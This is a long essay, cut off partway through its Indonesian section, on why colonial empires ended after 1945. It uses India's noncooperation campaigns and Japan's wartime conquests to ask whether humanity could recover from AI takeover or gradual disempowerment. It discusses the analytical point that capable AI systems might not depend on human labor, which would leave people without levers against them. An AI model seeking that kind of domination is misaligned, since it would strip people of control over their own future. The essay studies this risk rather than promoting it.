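# Why colonial empires ended after 1945, and whether domination by AI could be reversed in the same way

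## What ended between 1945 and 1975, and why it bears on AI

Decolonization was the breakup of the overseas empires into sovereign states, mainly between 1945 and 1975. At the end of the Second World War, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal still claimed most of Africa, much of southern and southeastern Asia, and islands in every ocean. Thirty years later they had lost nearly all of this territory, and few governments would still publicly defend the belief that one people may properly govern another from overseas.

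An empire, as the term is used here, is a state that governs other peoples from its own center and denies them an equal share in governing. The ruling country is the metropole, and its colonies are the territories it governs from a distance. Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, use "empire" more broadly, to cover land empires as well as overseas ones, and also informal empires, in which a strong country steers the economy of a weaker one without annexing it. That breadth makes it hard to say when any empire ended, since economic control can easily continue after formal rule ends. Formal overseas rule is a narrower subject, but its end can be dated.

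In a colony of extraction, a small number of officials, soldiers and merchants from the colonizing country lived off what the local people and their land produced. Migrants to a colony of settlement came to stay, took the land for themselves, and built their own society there.

The difference often determined how much the people whom Europeans had first conquered gained from independence. Most of the Americas broke with Europe between 1776 and 1826, but Klose points out in *Decolonization and Revolution* that control passed to the descendants of European settlers, not back to the indigenous population. Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew French rule and declared independence in 1804, is the major exception. Canada, Australia and New Zealand moved gradually toward independence up to 1931, also under settler governments. Klose counts all of these as decolonization, on a four-phase timeline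 that runs to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, but in very few of them did a conquered people escape its conquerors' rule.

In *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, the historians Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) define decolonization in a way that singles out the wave after 1945. They define it partly as the breakup of several intercontinental empires into nation-states within roughly three decades. They also include a change of norms, in which rule by an elite whom most of the population regard as alien occupants lost its legitimacy, in all likelihood for good. Until then, everyone concerned had taken for granted that when one empire fell, another would move in. When Spain lost the Philippines in 1898, the islands went to the United States, which then fought a long war against the Filipino nationalists. Jansen and Osterhammel leave out the Soviet Union, with some hesitation, because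 local people held far more of the power in the Soviet republics than in any overseas colony, and racism played little part in the republics' exit.

### How much ended, and how fast

Jansen and Osterhammel count 163 colonies in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995. The series starts before the First World War, so it includes some changes that happened before 1945. The number of people living in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies fell more steeply, from about 644 million in 1938 (excluding self-governing British dominions such as Canada) to about 2 million when the two historians wrote.

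The United Nations gives a higher starting figure of 750 million people in 1945, almost a third of the world's population. The two figures are for different years and probably cover different lists of territories, but by either count the number of people under colonial rule fell by more than 99 percent.

UN membership is another rough measure of the same change. It rose from 51 in 1945 to 82 in 1957 and 144 in 1975. But India was a founding member while Britain still governed it, and some later members were European states, such as Italy and Austria, that had not taken part at the start. Still, the big jump came from Africa. Jansen and Osterhammel count eighteen new members in 1960 alone, while the UN's membership list shows seventeen, made up of sixteen African states and Cyprus.

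By 1975 the sizable exceptions to decolonization were Hong Kong, Rhodesia and South West Africa, now Namibia. Nearly two million people live in the territories that remain today, according to *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (Mishra, 2026). Apart from Western Sahara, these are mostly small islands, and some are not agitating for change. Jansen and Osterhammel doubt, for example, that Gibraltar's 32,000 inhabitants feel much of an urge toward full self-government. In October 2026 the United States called for abolishing the UN committee that reviews these territories, saying it had outlived its purpose, according to Infobae's *EEUU pide disolver el comité de la ONU sobre descolonización* (2026).

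Colonial rule ended faster than the people in charge expected. After 1945 a number of colonial experts could see that European rule in Asia was ending, but Jansen and Osterhammel report that almost all of them believed it would last in Africa. British and French leaders did plan to hand over power, but they imagined a peaceful process lasting decades, with successors they trusted who would stay friendly and even grateful. Very little of it happened that way. Britain, which had a long history of changing the form of its empire, was the least surprised, while the Dutch were especially stubborn in believing that Indonesia was theirs for good. The claim about "almost all" experts is two historians' judgment of a profession, not a count of recorded forecasts. Still, these experts had better information about the colonies than most people, and they were proved wrong within about fifteen years of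 the war's end.

Thomas and Thompson argue that the empires were not bound to fall. Many colonial subjects, particularly in French-speaking Africa, rejected colonialism without asking for a separate state. They wanted political inclusion, social entitlements and respect within the empire, and thought they could get them. Others wanted a complete break. For some time either side could have won, and the contest was often bloody. The partition of India in 1947 drove about 15 million people from their homes, and France fought long wars in Indochina and then in Algeria.

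The fall of the colonial empires would be evidence about domination in general if it had been certain to happen. But if particular events caused it, anyone hoping to draw a general lesson has to know which events those were and whether anything like them could happen again.

### Where historians look for the causes

Jansen and Osterhammel think it naive to ask why the overseas empires ended at all. They prefer narrower questions that invite comparison: why the process began when it did, why some colonial powers steered it while others lost control of it, and why colonial rule ended violently in one colony and fairly calmly in another. Historians look for answers at three levels.

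At the imperial level, historians study the ruling country, including its party politics, its finances, and how its leaders ranked the colonies among their spending priorities. At the local level, they study a single colony or region, including its movements, its social divisions, and the colonial state's dealings with the local people who helped run it. At the international level, they study factors beyond any one empire, such as superpower rivalry, diplomatic crises, the United Nations, and the support that liberation movements gave one another across imperial borders.

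Klose uses other names for much the same scheme (metropolitan, peripheral and international theories) and treats the end of colonial rule as the joint result of all three kinds of cause. The levels sort causes by where they arose but don't show how much each one mattered, which may differ between India and Angola.

### What AI has to do with it

Some writers on AI draw on colonial history. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* likens humanity today to the Aztecs and the Māori on the eve of their first contact with Europeans. That comparison is about how empires began, but they also ended. Thomas and Thompson observe that colonial peoples ejected rulers who, with only rare exceptions, had greater access to military power. This seems reassuring, because if hundreds of millions of people could get rid of better-armed rulers within a generation, perhaps humanity could also recover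 from losing control to machines.

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes. Disempowerment means humanity losing meaningful influence over its future, whether suddenly or gradually. A takeover would be one way this could happen, but there are others.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three conditions that "disempowerment" can cover:

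- Domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and social ties.
- Disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilization.

Colonial rule meant domination and much disenfranchisement almost by definition. How far it also incapacitated people varied widely from place to place. Bales's distinction between these three conditions is useful because AI could in principle cause one without the others. For example, people might live comfortably but have no influence over their civilization's future.

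Domination by AI need not take a conquest. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe another route in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is summarized in *human empowerment in an ai society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In their account, as people hand over more and more of the work of the economy, the state and culture to machines, those systems rely less on human participation and drift away from human interests.

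Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous." Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, take the threat seriously. The comparison with empire bears on what people could do after losing control to AI, not on how likely that loss is.

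*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of getting it back. The paper adds that this could happen even if people survived and prospered. The same test can be applied to smaller groups. Most colonial subjects in 1938 were disempowered, but not permanently, because they still had means of recovering power, although many experts of the day did not believe they did.

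The comfort looks less secure when we consider those means, because the rulers needed the people they ruled. Most of the soldiers who marched off to band music when Britain handed over a colony were not British, as Jansen and Osterhammel mention. India, though plainly a colony, was given a seat among the founders of the League of Nations in 1919, partly to honor its military service to Britain. Rulers also needed people to grow the export crops, pay the taxes and keep the files. From here on, "dependence" means a ruler's need for what the ruled supply, whether labor, taxes, soldiers, clerks or plain obedience.

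When rulers depend on the people they rule, those people have something to withhold. More generally, a lever is anything by which the ruled, or others on their behalf, can make continued domination burdensome or impossible. Strikes and mutinies can be levers. So can a foreign government's threat to cut off credit, which works even if the ruler needs nothing from the colony. This distinction matters for AI because very capable systems might have little to gain from human labor, as Bales notes. If so, the levers that rest on dependence would disappear first, and the value of the colonial precedent would depend on what else had pushed the rulers out.

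The settler colonies are a warning that an empire can end and leave the people it conquered about where they were. In Australia and Canada, where settlers eventually did most of the work themselves, rule from London ended without the Indigenous peoples regaining control. Disease and the number of settlers were also major causes, so labor is not the whole explanation.

Three questions help to pull these causes apart in any particular colony:

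1. What did the ruler depend on?
2. Who withdrew it?
3. What else forced the decision?

How much a colony could hurt the metropole by withholding something will differ from one colony to the next, and for some it may turn out to be little. A metropole that was losing money on a territory and had no pressing military use for it was in a weak position to resist demands for independence, but it was also hard to hurt by withholding anything.

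The second question is needed because a ruler can depend on millions of people for generations without their ever acting together to stop supplying what the ruler needs. Who stops also matters. A colonial government could often outlast a strike by plantation workers, but it could hardly govern once its own police and clerks stopped obeying. Colonial states relied heavily on local collaborators, and one branch of the local history that Jansen and Osterhammel describe covers how those states became unable to keep them.

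The third question helps avoid crediting the ruled with what somebody else did. Japan's empire is the clearest case. According to Jansen and Osterhammel, no national liberation organization had managed to challenge the Japanese in any of their colonies or later conquests before the war ended in 1945. Korean labor was useful to Japan, and Koreans had strong reasons to withhold it, but Japanese rule in Korea ended because of US military power.

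## India, 1919–1942: mass noncooperation and the theory that power rests on consent

Between 1920 and 1942 Indians tried three times to end British rule by refusing to cooperate with it. The idea was plausible because few of the people governing India were British. In 1946 a minister told the House of Commons that India's central, provincial and subordinate civil services had some 500,000 officers, of whom only 2,000 to 3,000 were Europeans (Hansard 1946). That is about one in two hundred, in a country of well over 300 million people.

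The Indian Civil Service, a small elite at the top of the administration, ran the districts. Ewing's *Administering India* says it never had more than 1,200 officers, while Quartz's *How the British did everything to keep Indians away from the civil services* gives 1,255 for 1919, only 78 of them Indian. By 1940 even this service had more Indians (625) than Europeans (575).

The civil police had an authorized strength of 917 officers and 195,387 other ranks in 1913, according to Hansard (1930). The rank and file were overwhelmingly Indian, but Britons kept most of the senior posts. The Indian police service, which supplied the commanders, had 493 Europeans and 184 Indians, according to Hansard (1937).

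Britain was more careful with the army. After the rebellion of 1857, which began among Indian soldiers, a commission set a ratio of one British soldier to two Indians for the army in Bengal. In 1930 the ratio for the whole Army in India was still 1 to 2.4, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1930).

Indian taxes on land, salt and liquor helped pay for all of this, and Indian farms and workshops supplied British buyers. Bhavnani and Jha (2018), in *Forging a Non-Violent Mass Movement*, put Britain's imports from India at £67 million in 1923.

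Britain depended far more on its Indian police and clerks than on other Indians. A tax strike would have taken months to seriously affect the government, and the government could function more or less indefinitely without Indian students in its colleges or Indian lawyers in its courts.

### From La Boétie to Sharp

The consent theory of power, on which the campaigns drew, holds that rulers have only the power their subjects' obedience gives them. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made the argument around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He asked how a tyrant with only one body and two hands could oppress whole cities, and answered that the tyrant's spies and enforcers came from among the oppressed. His subjects didn't need to fight him, because he would fall once they stopped supporting him. La Boétie thought they rarely stopped, partly out of habit and partly because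 a handful of favorites profited from the tyrant, hundreds profited from the favorites, and thousands profited from the hundreds.

Mohandas Gandhi made a similar argument about an empire in *Hind Swaraj* ("Indian Home Rule"), which he wrote in 1909. He argued that Indians had handed India to the English, rather than losing it to English strength, because they wanted the trade and their princes sought English help against one another. He thought Indians were still keeping the English there, and that a petition to the government would carry weight only if the petitioners were prepared to stop obeying it.

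Gandhi called his method satyagraha, roughly "holding to the truth," and it required people to accept punishment without hitting back. Later writers often distinguish principled nonviolence, based on morality, from strategic nonviolence, based on what works. Mantena (2023) thinks this distinction is misleading because Gandhi tied self-discipline and suffering to political strategy (*Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics*).

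The American scholar Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a general theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler has no power of his own. His power comes from sources outside him: authority, people who serve him, their skills, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the means to punish.
2. Each of these sources depends on other people's cooperation.
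3. This holds for punishment too, because police, soldiers and jailers have to carry out their orders.
4. People obey from habit, fear, self-interest, a sense of duty or a lack of confidence, and any of these can change.
5. If enough people withhold obedience for long enough, in spite of punishment, the sources of power shrink and the ruler must bargain or fall.

"Consent" is stretched here to cover a peasant who pays his tax because the police would otherwise take his cattle. Sharp could accept this, since his argument needs only that the peasant is able to refuse. But the argument then depends mostly on its third step. If the police keep seizing cattle, the peasants have to hold out until the government runs short of money or men, and they may well starve first.

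Sharp and Gandhi also valued nonviolence for different reasons. The historian Hardiman (2014) notes in *Nonviolent Resistance in India 1916–1947* that Sharp recommended it because it gets better results, whereas for Gandhi the means mattered more than the ends.

### Noncooperation, 1920–22

In 1919 the government passed the Rowlatt Act, which let it restrict political activity and suspend the ordinary rights of people accused of sedition. Gandhi responded with his first all-India protest. In April soldiers fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar, and Hardiman believes the outrage contributed directly to the much larger movement that followed.

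That movement aimed to win swaraj, or self-rule, within a year and to preserve the Ottoman sultan as caliph of Sunni Islam, a cause that brought in many Muslims. Following the consent theory, Gandhi planned for Indians to withdraw their cooperation in stages, leaving what Britain needed most until last. They would first give up British titles and honors, then resign from government jobs, then leave the army and police, and finally refuse to pay taxes.

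Most of the later stages never happened. Hardiman finds that most bureaucrats kept serving the British throughout the period, and that the army and police stayed largely loyal.

On 4 February 1922, police at Chauri Chaura, a town in northern India, shot dead three demonstrators. The crowd burned down the police station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi called off the campaign across India before any general tax strike had begun, and the movement obeyed. The government had conceded nothing important by the time a court sentenced Gandhi to six years in prison.

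Hardiman knows of no meaningful figures for how many people took part in any of the great campaigns, though he thinks Noncooperation and Quit India were almost certainly the two largest. Bhavnani and Jha call Noncooperation small compared with what came later, and say it led to little lawbreaking outside the towns. These scholars may be measuring different things, since Gandhi attracted large crowds and most people in them were not breaking any law.

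The campaign did change the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party. Under Gandhi's reforms, committee members had to give up any government position, and lawyers in the leadership had to stop practicing. Lawyers made up 65 percent of the delegates to the party's governing committee in 1919 and 21 percent in 1923, although the occupations of another 42 percent of the 1923 delegates are unknown. Members could now rise through sacrifice, such as going to prison, as well as through wealth or social position. Congress also gained committees down to the village level. But in the years after the campaign, Hindus and Muslims rioted against each other in towns with no earlier record of such riots.

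### Civil Disobedience, 1930–34

In January 1930 Congress declared complete independence as its goal, and Gandhi set out eleven narrower demands. He chose salt as the first target. The government taxed it and controlled its production, so anyone who lived near the sea could break the law by making some. After Gandhi's march to the coast that spring, people also boycotted foreign cloth, protested against liquor sales and, in parts of Gujarat in western India, refused to pay land tax. These actions reduced government revenue and trade, but the police and the administration kept working.

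The government arrested people in the tens of thousands, and police beat demonstrators with heavy sticks, sometimes killing them. At Peshawar in April, soldiers fired on an unarmed crowd. The authorities admitted to about 30 deaths, while nationalists claimed 200 to 250. Some soldiers there refused to shoot, as Sharp's third step requires, but their refusal remained an isolated case, and courts-martial sent them to prison. In all of 1930, the police called on troops for help only ten times, according to Hansard (1931).

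Still, the viceroy, Lord Irwin, negotiated. The Gandhi–Irwin Pact of 1931 met some of the eleven demands at least partly, and Gandhi went to London for a conference where the nationalists gained little. When Congress resumed the campaign in 1932, the government banned the party and broke up its meetings, and this second round failed.

The larger concession came afterward, when the Government of India Act of 1935 gave elected Indian ministers control of the provinces. In 1937 a substantial share of Indians voted for the first time. Bhavnani and Jha credit Civil Disobedience for these changes. It probably did speed them up, but Hardiman points out that Britain had been slowly handing over local and provincial powers throughout these years, so the campaign was not the only cause. Britain also kept control of foreign policy and defense. In 1939 the viceroy declared India at war with Germany without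 consulting Indian leaders, and the Congress ministers resigned in protest.

### Quit India, 1942

Congress began with a deliberately small protest. In 1940 and 1941, about 20,000 people broke the law one by one and went to jail, hoping to win a promise of independence after the war. Britain then offered self-government after the war in return for help fighting it, but the talks collapsed. On 8 August 1942, with Japan's army in neighboring Burma, Congress demanded that Britain leave at once.

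The government had been preparing since 1940. In *When Nonviolence Failed*, Bhavnani and Jha describe how they found the secret list of more than 1,500 organizers whom officials thought most capable of running a mass movement. The provinces were to arrest all of them together after an exchange of code words by telegram, and did so in the early hours of 9 August.

Within a day the protests turned from mostly peaceful to mostly violent. Crowds tore up railway lines and burned property, including tax and debt records. The government briefly lost control of several districts, and the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill that it was the gravest rising since 1857. To suppress it he used eight British brigades, 57 Indian battalions, and aircraft that machine-gunned crowds. By the end of 1943 the authorities had made 91,969 arrests, and police had opened fire 301 times. The official death toll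 was 1,060, which Hardiman considers almost certainly a gross underestimate.

Bhavnani and Jha's 2018 draft reports around 60,000 arrests within hours in the first sweep. This seems too high, because the operation's list had about 1,500 names and its orders were to avoid filling the jails. The figure may well cover a longer period.

The government suppressed Quit India within months, using mostly Indian units, and conceded nothing. Britain went on governing while the Congress leaders spent the rest of the war in prison.

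### Who was willing to refuse

The consent theory describes what happens once people stop obeying, but it explains less about why they stop when they do. Bhavnani and Jha looked for an answer in the economic shocks of the Great Depression. For each district of British India, they estimated how far the value of the goods it exported to Britain had fallen between the early 1920s and the early 1930s. They compared these losses with the Congress vote in 1937, the 1942 protests recorded in secret intelligence reports, and Congress membership in 1946.

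The average district lost 47 percent of its export value. Support for Congress in 1937 was highest in districts with moderate losses, around 30 to 40 percent, and lower both in those that lost the most and in those that gained from Britain's new trade preferences.

Bhavnani and Jha explain this by whether farmers could switch from export crops to food. Those who could had less reason to value the empire's markets or the landlords who gave them access to trade. Congress offered them land reform, and it offered Indian industrialists protection from British goods. Farmers who couldn't switch still needed foreign buyers, so Congress's plan to close off trade had little appeal for them, however badly they were doing. If this is right, the empire and its subjects depended on each other, and people became more willing to defy the empire once they needed it less.

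The study is an unfinished draft with limits. Most adults had no vote in 1937, and the official returns that Bhavnani and Jha used list a party's votes only where its candidate came first or second. Districts with moderate losses may also have differed from the rest in ways the study's controls miss. But similar patterns appear in three separate measures taken over nine years, which makes a fluke less likely.

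They also tried to find out what kept protest peaceful. In Bombay and Sind, districts with more local Congress organizations in 1932 had more protest of every kind in 1942, but the difference was larger for nonviolent protest than for violent protest. They take this, together with the sudden turn to violence after the arrests, as a sign that the organizers had been holding the violence back. That is plausible, but the arrests would also have made people angry, and the timing alone can't show whether the violence came from that anger or from the loss of the organizers' restraint.

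The leaders on the list came mainly from districts with a record of nonviolent protest in the early 1930s. Once Bhavnani and Jha allowed for that record, a history of violent protest made no significant difference to how many names a district had on the list. Officials seem to have feared the organizers of peaceful noncooperation more than they feared rioters.

### When the ruler does not need the people who refuse

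Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1970) that Gandhi's strategy worked only because he faced England, and that it would have ended in massacre against Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Russia. This objection about cruelty is weaker than it sounds, because even a cruel ruler who needs workers has to keep enough of them alive and working, and some very brutal governments have fallen to unarmed movements. The effect of cruelty also varied in India. The Amritsar massacre increased opposition, while the much wider killing of 1942 helped end a revolt.

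A deeper objection is that refusal hurts a ruler only if he depends on the people who refuse. Strikes in South Africa hurt because white-owned industry depended on Black labor. Settlers who did most of their own work, as in Australia, had little to fear from a strike by the people whose land they took. If the ruler wants those people gone, their refusal to take part in his economy may even suit him. Sharp's first two steps can still be true in such a case, since the ruler does depend on somebody, but he doesn't depend on the people he oppresses.

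In *Nonviolence and Israel/Palestine* (1989), the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung argued that when the oppressed have no hold over a ruler, their refusal has to work through intermediaries on whom he does depend. They may be able to move a group closer to him, which can move another closer still, until the pressure reaches people he can't do without. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. It also deals with a psychological difficulty, because a ruler who regards his subjects as barely human won't be troubled by their suffering, though he may be troubled when people like himself begin to object.

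Some of this applies to India even though Britain did depend on Indians. The police and soldiers, British voters and Britain's allies were all intermediaries with ties to both sides. In 1942 the government used censorship to keep news of the rising from the voters and allies, and Linlithgow told Churchill that they had so far hidden its scale from the world.

Galtung's reply preserves nonviolence as a method, but only if every link in the chain holds. The people in the middle must care enough to act, and the ruler must need them enough to give way. The theory does not guarantee that such people exist.

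### What the record since 1900 shows

India is a single case, and a famous one. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to compare all the major campaigns they could find. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, their dataset covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. About a third were mainly nonviolent. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its full goal within a year of its peak and had clearly caused that result.

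Hardiman worked out the exact rates from the book's appendix:

| | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| Violent campaigns | 25% | 13% | 62% |

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to the number of people who take part. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to win over police and soldiers. Among nonviolent campaigns that drew at least 1.5 percent of the population, more than 80 percent succeeded. Campaigns against foreign occupation, a category that includes anticolonial movements, did worse than campaigns against domestic dictators, so the overall figures probably overstate how well nonviolence works against empires.

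Chenoweth and Stephan code the Indian movement as a single campaign, from 1919 to 1945, and call it a partial success. Hardiman understands the 1919 start, but 1945 marks neither the last mass campaign nor independence. An end date of 1942 might have made it a failure, and 1947 a success. He prefers to divide the nationalist struggle into eight campaigns. By the one-year test, only the boycott of the Simon Commission, an all-white body that Britain sent in the late 1920s to plan India's constitution, fully succeeded. The link between a campaign's size and its success doesn't hold in India either, since Hardiman judges the two biggest campaigns to have failed.

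The results also depend on how cases entered the dataset. Chenoweth and Stephan drew on campaigns that historians had already studied, and they accept that many others, both violent and nonviolent, were missed or crushed early. If peaceful protests that fizzled out are harder to find than failed armed revolts, the nonviolent success rate will look too high. People may also choose nonviolence where they already have a decent chance of success, in which case the method gets credit for the circumstances. The *Guest Editors' introduction* to a *Journal of Peace Research* special issue on nonviolence lists related concerns among the field's main problems, including the divided aims of many campaigns and the difficulty of judging revolutionary success.

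Both nonviolent and violent revolutions have since become much less likely to succeed. Citing Chenoweth's later work, Peace Magazine reported around the end of 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones.

Greater brutality is probably not the main cause. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal force, compared with 80 percent from 1900 to 2006, but that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become rarer. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) gives two causes, smarter governments and changes within the movements. Participation has fallen, and more movements now include a violent fringe. Governments have become better at keeping elites loyal and at infiltrating and dividing their opponents, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017). Loyal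 elites are the upper part of La Boétie's pyramid, so rulers appear to be protecting the support they most need.

### What noncooperation won by itself

In India, noncooperation on its own worked best when its demands were limited. Hardiman identified 46 local movements between 1916 and 1947 that took place when no national campaign was under way, 34 of them nonviolent. They succeeded much more often than the national campaigns, because an official could meet a specific demand without giving up the country. Civil Disobedience partly fits this pattern, since Britain could concede some of the eleven points, and later provincial self-government, while keeping control of the army.

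The national campaigns also did damage that a one-year test does not measure. They destroyed the legitimacy of British rule for many Indians and weakened British control of many districts. They turned Congress from a club of professionals into a party that could win elections, as it did in 1937 and 1946, and could run a government. Without that change, Britain would have had no obvious successor to hand power to, and Indians would have had less reason to expect one.

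But Britain outlasted all three campaigns because enough of the clerks, policemen and soldiers it most needed kept working. At the end of 1942 it still held India, and the Congress leadership was in jail. Britain left less than five years later, but by then it was in debt to India after the world war. It also had reason to doubt its own Indian forces, because the Indian National Army had fought on Japan's side and there had been a naval mutiny in 1946.

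## Malaya and Indonesia, 1941–1949: Japan's conquests and the failed Dutch return

Japan overran the European colonies of Southeast Asia in the winter of 1941–42, which is why its army was in Burma when Congress launched Quit India in August 1942. Japan attacked British Malaya in December 1941 and took the peninsula in less than two months, according to Singapore's National Library Board (2013). The last Allied troops withdrew to Singapore on 31 January 1942, and their commander surrendered on 15 February.

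Anzac Portal's *Fall of Singapore 1942* puts the number of prisoners at about 130,000, and the reference publisher EBSCO gives 138,000. But the National Library Board counts only about 85,000 Allied men at the start of the battle for the island, so the higher figures probably include soldiers captured farther north since December. By any of these counts, the Allies outnumbered the Japanese.

The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, fell three weeks later. The commander of the Dutch colonial army accepted surrender terms on Java on 8 March and broadcast the order the next day (Dutch Australian Cultural Centre, *The collapse that brought Dutch military operations to Australia*). Japan did not take central and northern Sumatra until later that month (Groen, 2016), but Dutch rule was over for the time being.

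### Prestige, administration and armies

Accounts of these defeats often merge three effects. The Europeans lost prestige, their administrations stopped working, and Japan gave military training to tens of thousands of local men. Each could have weakened colonial rule on its own, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The most familiar explanation is the loss of European prestige. EBSCO writes that the fall of Singapore shattered the myth of British invincibility in Asia, and Thomas (2014), in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, says much the same of the European empires in general. People who had watched a European army surrender to an Asian one very plausibly thought differently about Europeans afterward. But it is hard to show how much this changed what they did, and many had been defying their rulers before 1941. The Communist Party in Malaya, for example, had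 been organizing strikes in the tin mines and at Singapore's naval dockyard since 1937.

The Japanese occupation also did visible damage to colonial administration. When the British came back to Malaya in 1945, they found malnutrition, outbreaks of smallpox, cholera and typhoid, and cities full of refugees. Thomas describes a military administration poorly equipped to cope and facing a Communist Party that had gained members and respect by resisting Japan. On Java, the Japanese weakened the priyayi, the aristocratic officials through whom the Dutch had governed the countryside, and strengthened nationalist and Muslim leaders. The Dutch would have had trouble restoring the old system even if nobody had fought them.

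Lebra's *Japanese-Trained Armies in Southeast Asia* (1977) puts the most weight on military training. She found that Japan had sponsored volunteer forces across the region. Some of these forces supplied the first officers of the postwar national armies, and several future rulers served in them, including Suharto in Indonesia and Ne Win in Burma. The historian Theodore Friend made a similar point about Indonesia, where the Dutch had trained native engineers and lawyers but had wanted very few native officers. In his view, the Japanese restored to Indonesians a military capacity that the Dutch had taken away.

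### Places that Japan never reached

If lost prestige were the main cause, colonies that Japan conquered should have become independent well before colonies it never reached, but Britain's colonies don't fit this pattern. Japan occupied almost all of Burma and none of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), yet they became independent a month apart, in January and February 1948. India, where Japan had barely crossed the border, became independent before both. Britain suffered its worst humiliation in Malaya but governed it until 1957, the same year it gave up the Gold Coast in West Africa.

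News of Singapore's fall may also have lowered Britain's standing in Colombo and Accra, as a defender of the prestige thesis could argue. If it did, the effect should have appeared in Africa soon after 1942, but Thomas finds that south of the Sahara even most anticolonial nationalists did not expect independence to come soon. The war did cause hardship there through forced labor, requisitioned food and rising prices, but Japan's victories aren't needed to explain these grievances.

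Madagascar is also a useful comparison. France's defeat by Germany in 1940 had damaged its prestige about as much as any colonial power's. In 1947 the French crushed a large revolt on the island, and perhaps 100,000 people died. People were willing to revolt against a humiliated ruler but lacked the means to win.

Asia as a whole left the European empires sooner than Africa did, and Thomas traces this partly to Japan's occupation and partly to American dominance in the Pacific afterward. The Europeans' loss of prestige may have made people in both continents more willing to resist, but it does little to explain why the Dutch had to fight for Indonesia while the British returned to Malaya without a fight. The Communist rebellion in Malaya, known as the Malayan Emergency, began only in 1948.

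### PETA and the revolt at Blitar

The most important Japanese-trained force in Indonesia was the Volunteer Army for the Defense of the Fatherland, or PETA in its Indonesian abbreviation. The Japanese commander on Java founded it on 3 October 1943 to help repel an Allied landing. By the end of the war it had around 37,000 men on Java, and a sister force on Sumatra had about 20,000, according to Wikipedia's *Defenders of the Homeland*.

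The Japanese knew that the people they were arming might turn on them. Notosusanto explains in *The Revolt of a PETA-Battalion in Blitar* how they tried to prevent this. PETA had no higher command of its own. Each battalion had Indonesian officers but answered directly to the local Japanese army, and the Japanese kept neighboring battalions from contacting one another.

The most serious challenge to this system came in February 1945 at Blitar, in eastern Java. The battalion there had spent months building fortifications alongside forced laborers and had seen them dying of malaria, dysentery and hunger. On 14 February some of the soldiers fired mortars at the hotel where the Japanese officers were staying and marched out of town in four columns. Their two main leaders were platoon commanders, both under 22.

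By then much of Japan's army on Java had left for the front. Indonesian auxiliaries filled many of the gaps, so Japan depended heavily on them, and it sent some of them after the rebels. The rebels had orders not to kill other Indonesians, and they hesitated. Their own battalion officers came out to plead with them, and the Japanese promised not to court-martial anyone who gave up peacefully. A Japanese colonel handed one of the leaders his sword as a pledge. No other battalion joined the revolt, since most heard nothing of it until much later. The last column returned within days, and a military court tried 55 men and sentenced six to death.

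Notosusanto relied mainly on interviews with survivors about twenty years later, who may have embellished details such as the sword. But the outcome is clear, and it counts against the consent theory. The Japanese needed the people who rebelled, yet still prevailed by keeping each group of soldiers from knowing what the others were doing.

No revolt larger than the one at Blitar threatened Japan's hold on Java before the surrender. *Decolonization as Moment and Process* likewise finds no serious challenge to Japanese rule across the empire. Guerrillas in Malaya and the Philippines fought the Japanese, and most of the Burmese army changed sides in 1945. These forces harassed or helped to defeat an army that was already losing to the Allies, but none drove it out alone. The empire had lasted fifty years, from the annexation of Taiwan in 1895, and it ended so abruptly under American attack that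 Japan had no chance to plan a withdrawal.

Indonesia is a weaker example of Japanese invulnerability than Korea or Taiwan, because its best-known nationalists mostly chose to cooperate. From September 1944 Japan promised Indonesians eventual independence. Friend argues that the nationalist leaders treated Japan's mobilization of the population as a means to their own end. They had good reason to wait, since they would have lost the organizations they were building if a rising failed, and the Allies were likely to remove the Japanese anyway.

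### The gap after Japan's surrender

Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945. Two days later, Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed the Republic of Indonesia. The Netherlands, which Germany had occupied until that May, had no force nearby that could stop them.

The Japanese now ordered the PETA battalions to disband and hand over their weapons, and most did. But their former officers soon called the men back, according to Kompas' *Japanese Era Voluntary Army, Embryo of Indonesian Defense* (2024), and most joined a new People's Security Body, which became the Republic's army that October. Suwondo (1996), in *The genesis of the Indonesian National Army and some political implications*, says men from the Japanese-trained forces made up most of this body at the start, especially its officers. The few Dutch-trained officers knew more about military science, and many took staff jobs or became instructors.

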